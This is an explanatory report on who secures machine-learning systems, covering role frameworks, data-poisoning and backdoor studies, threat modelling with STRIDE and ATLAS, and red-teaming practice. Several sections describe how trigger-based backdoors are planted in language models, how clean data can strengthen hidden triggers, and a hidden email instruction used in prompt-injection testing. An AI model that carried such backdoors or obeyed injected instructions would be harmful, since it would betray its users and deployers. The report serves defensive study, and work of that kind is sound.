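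Having a product security engineer at all nine stages is reassuring only if that person understands models, and OpenSSF's description of the role doesn't mention experience with machine learning. Elsewhere, the guide tells organisations to assign security practitioners "with appropriate skills" to the MLOps team, and to recruit or train people if they have none. A manager who reads only the map could easily assign an ordinary product security engineer to all nine stages without checking for those skills.

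Three of the roles that OpenSSF describes in detail are not on the map. The *data governance analyst* makes sure that the data in ML pipelines complies with privacy law and internal policy. According to the biography, her main difficulty is that she cannot see where data goes once it enters a pipeline. The *security governance lead* decides what counts as "secure enough" for development environments, tools and internal infrastructure. The *cloud platform administrator* sets up and secures the cloud services on which models train and run. Omitting the administrator is odd, because badly configured cloud services were one of the two leading causes of AI-related breaches in IBM's 2026 study. The IT infrastructure engineer might do some of the same work, but appears only at stages 5 and 6.

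OpenSSF says it left executives off the map to concentrate on technical roles with oversight of specific stages. The two governance roles may be missing for the same reason, since their work is not tied to one stage. But the product security engineer also works across stages, and OpenSSF handled that by listing the role nine times.

The guide has no persona for domain experts or lawyers, although its advice depends on both. On data engineering, OpenSSF says that an anomaly in the data may be an attack or a real event, and calls subject-matter experts "crucial" for telling which. It also says that a team needs legal and contractual authority to process sensitive data. The map assigns this stage to a security engineer and a data engineer, neither of whom can normally grant that authority.

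OpenSSF's map lists two to four roles per stage without identifying which of them decides, although OpenSSF says it shows who is accountable at each point. The Cloud Security Alliance's RACI tables are more useful for establishing accountability because they list who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The map works better as a guide to which kinds of technical contributor might use OpenSSF's tools, which was part of its purpose.

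### The SecMLOps framework

Zhang and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In *research and planning*, the business stakeholder sets the goals and, usually with outside security experts, works out which laws and standards apply. The team then lists what it has to protect, analyses the threats and writes security requirements and policies. In *design*, the solution architect chooses the technologies, the model and the data sources. In *development*, data engineers prepare the data, data scientists train and validate the model, software and DevOps engineers help automate the process, and the MLOps engineer coordinates the work. In *deployment*, the MLOps engineer keeps the system running while the SecMLOps engineer revises the security monitoring and the incident response plans.

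The framework therefore includes outside experts as advisers to the business stakeholder and the architect. They help at the start, when the team decides what the system needs, but nothing in their role would bring them back two years later to examine a strange batch of data. Most are security experts, even where the subject is regulation. Zhang and colleagues recommend working with legal and compliance teams to keep up with new rules, but don't include those teams among the eight roles.

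The SecMLOps engineer handles regulatory compliance, carries out security assessments, monitors the system, leads incident response and promotes awareness among colleagues. That is a lot for one role, and it has the same person help choose the security controls and later judge whether they work. Zhang and colleagues warn that small teams may have to merge roles and so lose some separation of duties, but duties are already poorly separated in their full list of eight roles.

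The paper is inconsistent about who needs to know adversarial ML, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. The summary table assigns this knowledge to the data engineer, and secure data ingestion and secure coding to the data scientist. In the accompanying text, the data scientist specialises in adversarial ML and the data engineer understands attacks on incoming data. The text is probably right, and the two table entries appear to have been swapped. Data scientists train the models, and in the paper's case study a data scientist demonstrates that a small alteration to an image can fool the detector.

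### What the pedestrian-detection study tested

The case study applies the framework to a system that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Zhang and colleagues divide the security work into seven activities, from describing the system to responding to incidents, and name the main roles for each. The SecMLOps engineer is a main role in six of the seven activities, and the solution architect in four. The data engineer and the software engineer are not main roles in any, though both advise on the controls.

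To rate each threat, the SecMLOps engineer estimates how likely it is, the architect estimates the damage to the system, and the MLOps engineer estimates the operational consequences. The worst category of damage includes injury to people. The system has to meet two safety standards for road vehicles. Because it films people in public places, it also has to comply with the European Union's data-protection law. The business stakeholder and the SecMLOps engineer handle these requirements, and no road-safety engineer or privacy lawyer takes part.

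The paper describes these activities as meetings among the role-holders, but does not state who they were, how many people took part or how long the work took. Its contributions statement credits Zhang with the investigation and Pincan Zhao with the data analysis. The paper gives no evidence that eight specialists met, and the roles may have been a way of organising the authors' own reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on a pedestrian detector using CityPersons, a public dataset with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from German cities. In the poisoning attack, they moved the labelled centres of pedestrians onto other objects, such as trees or streetlights, with a probability of 10 per cent. The other two attacks used standard methods, FGSM and DeepFool, to make small changes to the images that the trained detector received. The defended version combined four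 techniques: mixing patches from different training images, stopping training early, training on attacked images, and transferring what the model had learned to a second model.

They scored the detector by its miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to find, averaged over nine limits on false alarms. For pedestrians who were reasonably large and visible, the results were:

- poisoning: 21.7 per cent without the defences, 12.8 per cent with them
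- FGSM: 35.6 per cent without, 14.9 per cent with
- FGSM and DeepFool together: 61.4 per cent without, 22.8 per cent with
- no attack: 9.9 per cent without, 11.4 per cent with

These large improvements under attack are evidence for the four techniques but not for the eight roles, since one capable data scientist could have applied all four techniques. Zhang and colleagues label the defended model "SecMLOps", which makes it easy to read the figures as a result for the whole framework. The experiment left out the access controls, the approval rules and the incident plan, which depend most on having the right people. A test of the staffing would compare what teams with and without a SecMLOps engineer caught when given the same system and attacks.

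The experiment shows that somebody has to decide whether a car should miss more pedestrians in return for protection against an attack that may never come. With no attack under way, the defences raised the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points, and in a separate run a stronger setting raised it from 11.3 to 23.65 per cent. This is a question about road safety, but the framework assigns security policy to the business stakeholder and the SecMLOps engineer, and its list of required knowledge includes nothing about roads for either role.

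## What data scientists, data engineers and ML engineers do for security

The trade-off in the pedestrian study, more missed pedestrians in return for protection against attacks, came to light only because somebody retrained the detector and measured it. That is work for ML practitioners, the collective name for data engineers, data scientists and ML engineers. They choose what data a model learns from, how it learns and which version customers use. Each job depends on what the one before it hands over:

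| Job | Receives | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Raw data and labels; the data scientist's specification; the threat model | A fixed, signed version of the dataset, with a record of its sources and checks |
| Data scientist | That dataset; candidate pretrained models; limits on acceptable error | A trained model, with its scores on ordinary and attacked inputs |
| ML engineer | That model and its scores; the pass marks for release | A running service, a register of every version and a way back to an earlier one |

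Security staff can protect the servers on which all this happens. Research on data poisoning suggests that they cannot take over the work itself.

### How little poisoned data is enough

The figure of 250 documents mentioned earlier comes from an unusually large experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, and the rest on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave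 normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a pretrained model with a smaller set of examples. The researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

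A data engineer therefore cannot assume that poison is harmless below some percentage. Reading a sample of the data does not help much. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Somebody who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

The study has limits. Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training. An automatic filter could probably also catch documents full of gibberish.

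But poisoned training data can look normal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its replies, all containing only integers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these included, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

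They found the same thing in an image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The classifier then read 9.8 per cent of other patched digits as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the same digits without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always contain both the name and the task of continuing numbers, so training can link German to the task. Ordinary questions do not involve that task, and no German appears. Clean lists contain the task without the German behaviour, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They put this into a simple regression model:

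L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when a question contains the trigger, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 per cent when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the similarity between 76 per cent and the measured 72 per cent is not a test of the model.

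The two studies may be compatible, even though clean data made little difference in one and was necessary in the other. Souly and colleagues never tested poison on its own. Their fine-tuning data always included harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals, which is the kind of contrast that mattered in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The newer result rests on two small language models and a digit classifier, using poison the researchers made themselves. One of the language models also learned German without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists.

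Even so, the result undermines the safeguard of testing a supplier's data on its own. A security engineer could quarantine the data, scan it, train a test model on it and find nothing wrong, but the data could still introduce a backdoor when the company mixes it with its own. A proper test requires training a model on the full mixture and looking for behaviour that appears only under some conditions, which takes much of a data scientist's expertise.

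### The data engineer: recording and checking data

For each batch of data, the data engineer records where it came from, when, who collected it and what anyone has done to it since. This provenance record is more useful when it is detailed. An entry such as "Customer feedback, March" would not have helped in the spam case, where the team needed to know which account had supplied each label.

Paid labellers can also corrupt training data. In a survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one respondent said that staff at a partner company who feared being replaced by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling. If the team records who made each label, a data engineer can compare people who labelled the same items and remove one person's work without discarding the rest.

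Once the team has approved a dataset, the data engineer records its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The training pipeline recomputes the hash before each run and stops if it doesn't match the stored one. An intruder who can change the dataset may be able to replace the stored hash too, so the data engineer also signs the hash with a secret key. Only someone with that key can create a valid signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. It makes sense for the security team to keep the secret key. As with Raff and colleagues' signed training examples, these checks prove only that nobody has changed the data since approval.

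Checks on incoming data have to catch problems that were there before the data arrived. A data engineer can compare each batch with earlier ones to see whether one source has grown suddenly, whether the proportion of "not spam" labels has jumped, or whether many examples share an unusual string. The engineer can usefully run the same comparison on the examples drawn for training, because the insider who changed the sampling ratio from 50 to 70 per cent altered no data file, and every hash would still have matched. These checks only find oddities, so a domain expert may have to decide whether the labels are wrong.

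Clarke and colleagues also propose removing or standardising the marks that a dataset's source can leave, such as a supplier's template or a tag naming the model that wrote the text, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this, but when they removed a similar mark, the users' names, from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90 per cent. If the proposal works, a data engineer should keep the source in the provenance record but out of the text that the model reads.

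The most common failure may be a lack of contact between data scientists and data engineers. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who build models or prepare data for them. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered or protected. "We just get it from [the client] and then we train," one said. A data engineer knew little about what the models needed. In such a company, a data engineer could spot a strange batch of data without knowing whether the change matters to the model, and the data scientist who would know never sees the batch.

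### The data scientist: vetting, training and measuring

Data scientists often start with a pretrained model made by people they don't know. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked developers how they vet such models. One read the loading scripts by hand to look for malicious code and preferred files in the SafeTensors format. SafeTensors files store a model's numbers without program code, whereas Python's pickle files can run code when loaded. Another developer opened a dataset's web page and read entries at random.

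Using SafeTensors files and reading documents at random are both sensible, but a SafeTensors file can hold backdoored weights just as easily as clean ones, and random reading would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) finds that reusing pretrained models creates complications that ordinary software dependencies do not. For example, a dependency scanner cannot detect what a model has learned, so the data scientist has to test for that, and should prefer a publisher who documents the training data.

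The next decision is how to train the model. *Adversarial training* adds attacked inputs to the training set so the model learns to resist them. *Differentially private training* limits the influence of any one record, which makes it harder to recover that record from the finished model. Neither protects against everything, and both can reduce accuracy. Mink and colleagues report that many early defences worked against known attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, often make models larger or less accurate.

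To measure robustness, the data scientist first defines what an attacker may change, for example every pixel by a small amount or any text at the end of an email. They then score the model separately on ordinary inputs and attacked inputs. The attacks have to target the defended model, since an attack designed for the undefended version will make the defence look better than it is. The report to the ML engineer should give both scores, the attack settings and the extra computation the defence needs, so that whoever approves the release can see the trade-offs. A separate team may later attack the model without knowing how the data scientist tested it.

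Backdoors need different measures. Souly and colleagues used three:

- attack success rate: how often the hidden behaviour appears when the trigger is present
- clean accuracy: how often the model behaves normally without the trigger
- near-trigger accuracy: how often it behaves normally when the input contains a similar but wrong trigger

A hidden trigger phrase in a fine-tuned model can be hard to find by testing, because a tester who guesses almost the right phrase will see nothing unusual. The team can test its checks by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the training data and seeing whether anybody notices.

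The typical failure is to measure only ordinary accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that security weaknesses can persist while the usual performance figures look strong. Only one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model against attacks before releasing it. Another came close by accident, telling colleagues, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model." Such informal testing finds odd inputs that cause mistakes, but it is unlikely to find the subtle alterations an attack program would compute.

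### The ML engineer: registry, retraining and rollback

An ML engineer deploys the model and records each version in a database called a *model registry*. A useful entry includes the hash of the weights, the exact versions of the dataset and code, the training settings, the pretrained model the version started from, its test scores, who approved it and where it is running. If a batch of data turns out to be bad, the ML engineer can use these entries to find every model trained on it.

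Automatic retraining is the part of the job most exposed to attack. *WAPP* (2026) examines a web firewall that learns from live traffic which requests to allow. An attacker who sends enough malicious requests while it is learning may get them onto the list of permitted ones. The paper proposes filtering out untrusted traffic before the firewall learns from it. The mail provider did something similar when it gave less weight to labels from new accounts. The ML engineer can also compare each retrained model with its predecessor on a fixed set of messages that no customer can influence, and hold the release for a person to review if the answers have shifted.

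To roll back a model, or return to an earlier version, the ML engineer first has to stop automatic retraining, because the next run may otherwise produce the same fault again. The last version trained on clean data may be several releases old, and it needs the data-preparation code it was built with. A model that expects 40 features will fail or misbehave if the current code supplies 45. Teams that delete old models to save storage, or have never practised a rollback, tend to discover these problems during an attack.

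Until somebody can predict how quickly training on clean data weakens a backdoor, restarting from weights that predate the poison is safer than training the poisoned model further. Souly and colleagues trained a model with a language-switching backdoor for at least 1,700 further steps on clean data. This slowly weakened the backdoor, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, in ways they could not explain.

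The people Mink and colleagues interviewed were weakest at monitoring. None watched a model for attacks, and several did not monitor their models at all. One occasionally compared current data with the previous month's, which might reveal heavy poisoning but not a few crafted inputs.

### How practitioners have seen the duty

ML practitioners can do this work only if they see it as their job, and the older studies suggest that most did not. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed an ML developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. Most also lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction puts the number at 25 of 28, while the results section gives 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies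 that gave no usable answer. The second figure is probably correct, since the accompanying table also adds up to 25.

Both professions tended to assume that someone else had dealt with the problem. Many security analysts expected popular ML libraries to already be secure against attacks on models, and some organisations that rented ML services relied on the provider for security. The sample included no start-ups, and most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, so the average company may well have been less prepared.

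*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important. But 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks on models that the researchers listed.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives the best early estimate of how often practitioners encountered attacks. Of the 139 respondents, 17.3 per cent reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack specific to machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning, and two of the evasion cases may have been accidents. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on ML were more worried about each attack, and reported more protective measures, than the other 99. Respondents with more general knowledge of machine learning were more worried about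 only two attacks, evasion and membership inference. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and the survey cannot show whether knowledge causes concern or concern leads people to read about attacks.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, similarly found that concern about attacks on ML was associated with a background in security (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures) but not significantly with a background in ML (0.101 and 0.056). A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none exists, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

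This is very weak evidence, because the survey had only 12 respondents and ten of them had worked in ML, leaving two for comparison. The researchers also ran six such tests. A standard correction for that lowers the significance threshold to about 0.008, and neither security result meets it. They recruited some respondents at a women-in-cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. The finding is believable mainly because it agrees with the larger survey.

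In the more informative recent study, Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers and surveyed another 86. Awareness was much higher than in the older studies, and 96 per cent of survey respondents rated checking the content of pretraining data as very or extremely important. But only 3 of the 16 interviewees described looking at what a dataset contained, and 5 described reviewing information about a pretrained model before using it. The researchers concluded that developers neglect the early stages and put most of their effort into later testing. However, the two groups answered different questions, and some interviewees may have done checks they did not mention. The study also covered AI failures of every kind, including biased and false answers, so it cannot show how much of this awareness concerned attackers.

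According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers of systems built on language models often leave security to the model itself, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who cannot fully judge the risk.

Practitioners who showed little concern were sometimes right. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* suggests that low concern may reflect a small attack surface, since many companies give outsiders little access to their models. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data. That is a good reason if it is true, but it does not rule out poisoning by resentful labellers, and it does not apply to any system that learns from its customers.

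### What training can fix and what needs a change in incentives

Mink and colleagues give the fullest account of why practitioners leave models undefended. They interviewed 21 people, recruited through the freelancing website Upwork, for an average of 80 minutes each. The advertisement did not mention security, so as not to attract people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial ML, and only one had ever put a defence in place. The participants were aged 23 to 37, and freelancers may differ from permanent staff, so the study is better at identifying obstacles than at showing how common they are.

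It groups the obstacles into three barriers.

Practitioners had little reason to learn about attacks and few good materials to learn from. Some regarded security and machine learning as separate fields. Practitioners learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Most of the available material was research papers, which many found hard to follow, or podcasts and blog posts, which explained attacks but seldom defences.

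Practitioners could not judge the risk of attacks. They did not test or monitor for them, and some misunderstood them. One offered a model to customers through a public interface but believed that evasion attacks required access to the company's internal servers. Another trusted the security team's general protections to stop customers from extracting training data through ordinary queries.

Nobody had clear responsibility for defending the model, and ML and security teams rarely met. Defences also competed with deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One participant said of short projects, "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses."

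Training helps most with misunderstandings. The participant with the public interface needed one correct fact, and several others wanted to learn more as soon as they heard of the problem. But a short lecture may not be enough. Some misconceptions arose during the interviews, right after the researchers had defined the attacks, and took detailed discussion to clear up. Three participants who had covered the subject at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence, so a course should have people attack a model and then repair it.

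Kakkad and colleagues tried a version of this by giving 15 students two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. But the students had volunteered as security enthusiasts, and the researchers measured opinions rather than skill. None of these studies tested whether trained practitioners build safer models.

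Judging the risk takes tools as well as knowledge. Free toolkits for attacking and testing models already existed in 2023, but no participant knew of any. Several said they would look for defences in the libraries and cloud services they already used. A company could therefore help a good deal by adding a robustness test to its standard pipeline, so that the test runs automatically.

Training does little about the third barrier, and the first is also partly a matter of incentives. People who learn only what their projects demand will probably skip an optional course on poisoning. Only one participant had been explicitly assigned to defend against attacks. That participant worked in defence contracting, where the team met such attacks regularly and had to persuade its own data suppliers that they were real. Other companies would have to create that pressure themselves, by naming the person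 responsible for each model's security, including hours for it in the project plan and refusing to release a model without a robustness score.

The conflict between security and accuracy is the hardest to settle. A participant who built models for a bank thought any loss of accuracy was unacceptable because it would cost the bank money, and that the security staff would have to adapt. About two thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' respondents expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or general performance. Even a well-trained data scientist has a good reason to leave out a defence if their manager looks only at accuracy. That changes only if the manager decides in advance how much accuracy the company will give up for protection and doesn't count the loss against the data scientist.

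## What security engineers, red teamers and incident responders do

Before deciding how much accuracy to give up for protection, a manager needs to know which attacks are likely and how much damage they would do. Finding this out is largely the job of security staff. Product security engineers try to foresee attacks while the team is still designing the system. Red teamers carry out attacks with permission, and incident responders investigate real ones.

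### The product security engineer

The security engineer starts with the threat model. A common method for ordinary software is STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining access one should not have). The engineer diagrams how data moves through the system and checks each part for the six threats.

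STRIDE helps the engineer list what could go wrong, but it has little on the steps an attacker would take. For those, the engineer can turn to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on ML systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), MITRE created ATLAS in 2021 as a machine-learning counterpart to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. ATLAS divides attacks into stages, from reconnaissance, in which attackers learn how the system works, to impact, in which they do the damage. Attackers may skip or repeat stages.

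Describing many attacks takes both catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes an ATLAS case in which a team found and copied a model's file and training data, used them to design misleading inputs, and sent those inputs to the live service. A security engineer would recognise the theft from ATT&CK but might not see why anyone would want the training data. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining the two catalogues when planning red-team exercises.

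### A threat-modelling session

Suppose the mail provider holds a session before it launches its spam filter. A product security engineer leads it, and a data engineer, a data scientist and an ML engineer attend.

They begin with the diagram, which shows how mail passes through the filter, how customers' marks enter a label store, and how each retrained version returns to the servers. The security engineer knows the servers and accounts, but has to ask the data engineer which labels reach the training set and the data scientist where the original pretrained model came from. Without those answers, the diagram would probably show the label store as an ordinary database, and nobody would notice that any customer can influence the model's weights.

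They then apply STRIDE to each part. Some of the results might be:

| Threat | Example in the spam filter | Question for the ML practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fraudster opens accounts that look like ordinary customers' | How many false labels would change the filter? |
| Tampering | An insider edits the training configuration | Would any test score move? |
| Repudiation | Nobody can show who approved a retrained model | Does the registry record the approver and the data? |
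| Information disclosure | An outsider uses the filter's scores to work out what was in the training data | Could the filter return a verdict without a score? |
| Denial of service | A flood of very long messages slows the filter | What happens to mail when the model does not answer? |
| Elevation of privilege | A pretrained model file runs hidden code on the training server | Which file formats does the training job load? |

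Evasion does not fit STRIDE's categories well. A spammer who rewords a message until it passes the filter has impersonated nobody and altered nothing inside the system. Zhang and colleagues, who used STRIDE on their pedestrian detector, classed altered images as spoofing. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modelling for applications with language models, warns that ordinary software security practices are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to ML. STRIDE-AI is an extended checklist, but a security engineer without it can still ask the data scientist what else might fool the model.

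Next, the security engineer uses the ATLAS stages to link separate threats into one attack. In the fake-invoice fraud described earlier, the fraudster might first send test messages to see what the filter blocks (reconnaissance). The false labels then build a lasting weakness into the model (persistence), the invoices get past the retrained filter (defence evasion) and customers pay them (impact). From this sequence, the engineer can see where the provider could interrupt the attack. For example, the provider could spot several hundred new accounts that do little except mark mail "not spam" before the filter is retrained and before the fraudster has taken any money.

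The group then has to rank the threats. ATLAS offers little help because it provides information about attacks but no scoring system, as *CORTEX* (2025) points out. Zhang and colleagues rated the likelihood of all six STRIDE threats for 16 parts of their detector. Only six of the 96 ratings were high. Five concerned the source of the incoming images or the channel that carries them, and the sixth was denial of service against the deployed detector. The paper's text also describes a high risk that adversarial examples will fool the deployed detector. The ratings matrix does not show this risk in the deployed detector's row, perhaps because the team had already counted altered images under spoofing.

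For the spam filter, the security engineer can judge that accounts are easy to open but can only guess how many false labels it would take to change the model. The data scientist can find out by retraining copies of the filter with 50, 500 and 5,000 false labels.

Finally, the security engineer turns the worst threats into rules:

- Only two named engineers may change the training configuration, and each change goes into a log that neither can edit.
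- The build server accepts only approved versions of packages, and checks the pretrained model's hash before loading it.
- The team does not release a retrained filter if accounts less than a month old supplied more than 1 per cent of its labels.

The engineer can write the first two almost alone but needs the data scientist's help with the third, because an overly strict limit would stop the filter from learning about new kinds of spam.

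### The red teamer

A threat model is mostly guesses, and the red teamer tests them. Before an exercise, the red teamer and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement: which systems to attack, which methods to avoid, what to do with any customer data that turns up, and whom to call if something breaks. The red teamer then picks goals from the threat model and tries to reach them as an attacker would.

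People come to this work from cybersecurity and AI, two fields that have had little contact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cybersecurity red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses or breaking into it by conventional means. Sinha and colleagues want companies to add AI experts to cybersecurity red teams, or cybersecurity experts to AI red teams, because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit.

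Others would keep work on AI flaws separate from cybersecurity, with its own bug-bounty programmes and reporting centres. They argue that cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. That objection is weaker for systems that can act, such as an AI mail assistant with access to customers' accounts, because most of the damage then happens outside the model. The gap may be smaller in practice than the review's count of published papers suggests, because commercial red teams publish little of what they do.

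### Testing for break-ins and testing for harmful output

"Red teaming" now covers two jobs that need different skills. One is testing for security breaches, in which an attacker steals data, gains access or makes the system do something unauthorised. For example, a tester hides an instruction in an email and sees whether the mail assistant forwards the customer's private messages. The result is usually clear, because the assistant either forwarded the messages or did not. The tester needs to understand networks, credentials and permissions, as well as prompt injection and evasion.

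The other job is testing for harmful output, such as abuse, dangerous instructions or bad medical advice. Even without an attacker, an ordinary user may get a harmful answer to an innocent question. Testers need to anticipate how people will talk to the system and know their language, laws and customs. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting specialists such as psychologists or virologists when the risk calls for it, and limiting how much disturbing material testers see.

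Grading is much harder in this second job. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of prompts for testing language models. One struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Two were unsure whether reciting a song's lyrics broke copyright. Another pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with ones that would not work, so the tester has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Some models also refuse in the first sentence and comply in the next.

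Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search for prompts that work, which usually goes with measuring the attack success rate. The reliability of that rate depends on the judgements used to calculate it, but none of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Nineteen tested only single messages, although a model that refuses a direct request may comply over several messages.

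The study is a good guide to the difficulties of grading, but it covers only harmful output because it excluded work centred on security exploits. It also has little information on who is allowed to stop a release or who has to fix a flaw, because fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry.

### Red teams inside organisations

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees included company red teamers, outside contractors, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

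Testing often came too late to change much. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding could delay the launch. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, known as the blue team, win. Another participant's team got into a weather-forecasting system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. The organisation's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders could not repair the flaw.

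Red teamers also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such testers can find flaws but would struggle to delay a release because of them.

Some of the work was closer to checking compliance than to imitating attackers. One tester received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. On another team, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing else. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it wanted to avoid being the least compliant in its industry and would "aim to be the second least".

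Sometimes the same people found problems and proposed repairs, which made handover easy and saved time. But a participant told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for bugs along the same lines and became less creative. Kalin and colleagues had proposed a compromise in 2021, a "purple team" that works with both attackers and defenders to turn successful attacks into defences.

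Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and Chinese rules on online content probably explain some of the keyword lists. But teams outside China also face pressure to release on time. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red teaming in industry has to compete for time within product release cycles. It also finds that policy analysts, domain experts and product managers increasingly do this work alongside AI researchers, and some of them may not know the terms for attacks.

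*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites Microsoft's published account of its red teaming, which warns that many teams test a model and neglect the product around it, and OpenAI's, which reports that the work can harm testers psychologically. The paper also cites research suggesting that most employees who serve as red teamers know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. This gap matters most in tests for harmful output, because grading the results depends on such knowledge.

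Automation could help small teams. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a success rate of roughly 85 per cent. Its builders say such work normally takes weeks. But they ran the demonstration themselves, on one model, and the tool classified the findings automatically, so the success rate depends on how accurate those classifications are. In interviews that predate the tool, eleven of the red teamers who spoke to Ren and colleagues had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. For now, a sensible division of labour is for software to generate and repeat attacks while people choose the goals and check a sample of the classifications.

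### Red teaming for show

Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, acts on it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems. The weather-forecasting test was performative in this sense, because the red team did its job but the flaw remained. Majumdar and colleagues also object that companies mostly test what they have already built, and argue that a red team should be involved from the start to ask whether the project needs AI at all.

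Among other remedies, Majumdar and colleagues propose involving the red team from the first plans until the system's retirement, giving it a dedicated blue team to work with, adopting standard report forms, and protecting outside researchers who act in good faith. Ren and colleagues also want to involve red teams earlier and to research the people who will use the system. These proposals are reasonable, but neither group tested them. Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

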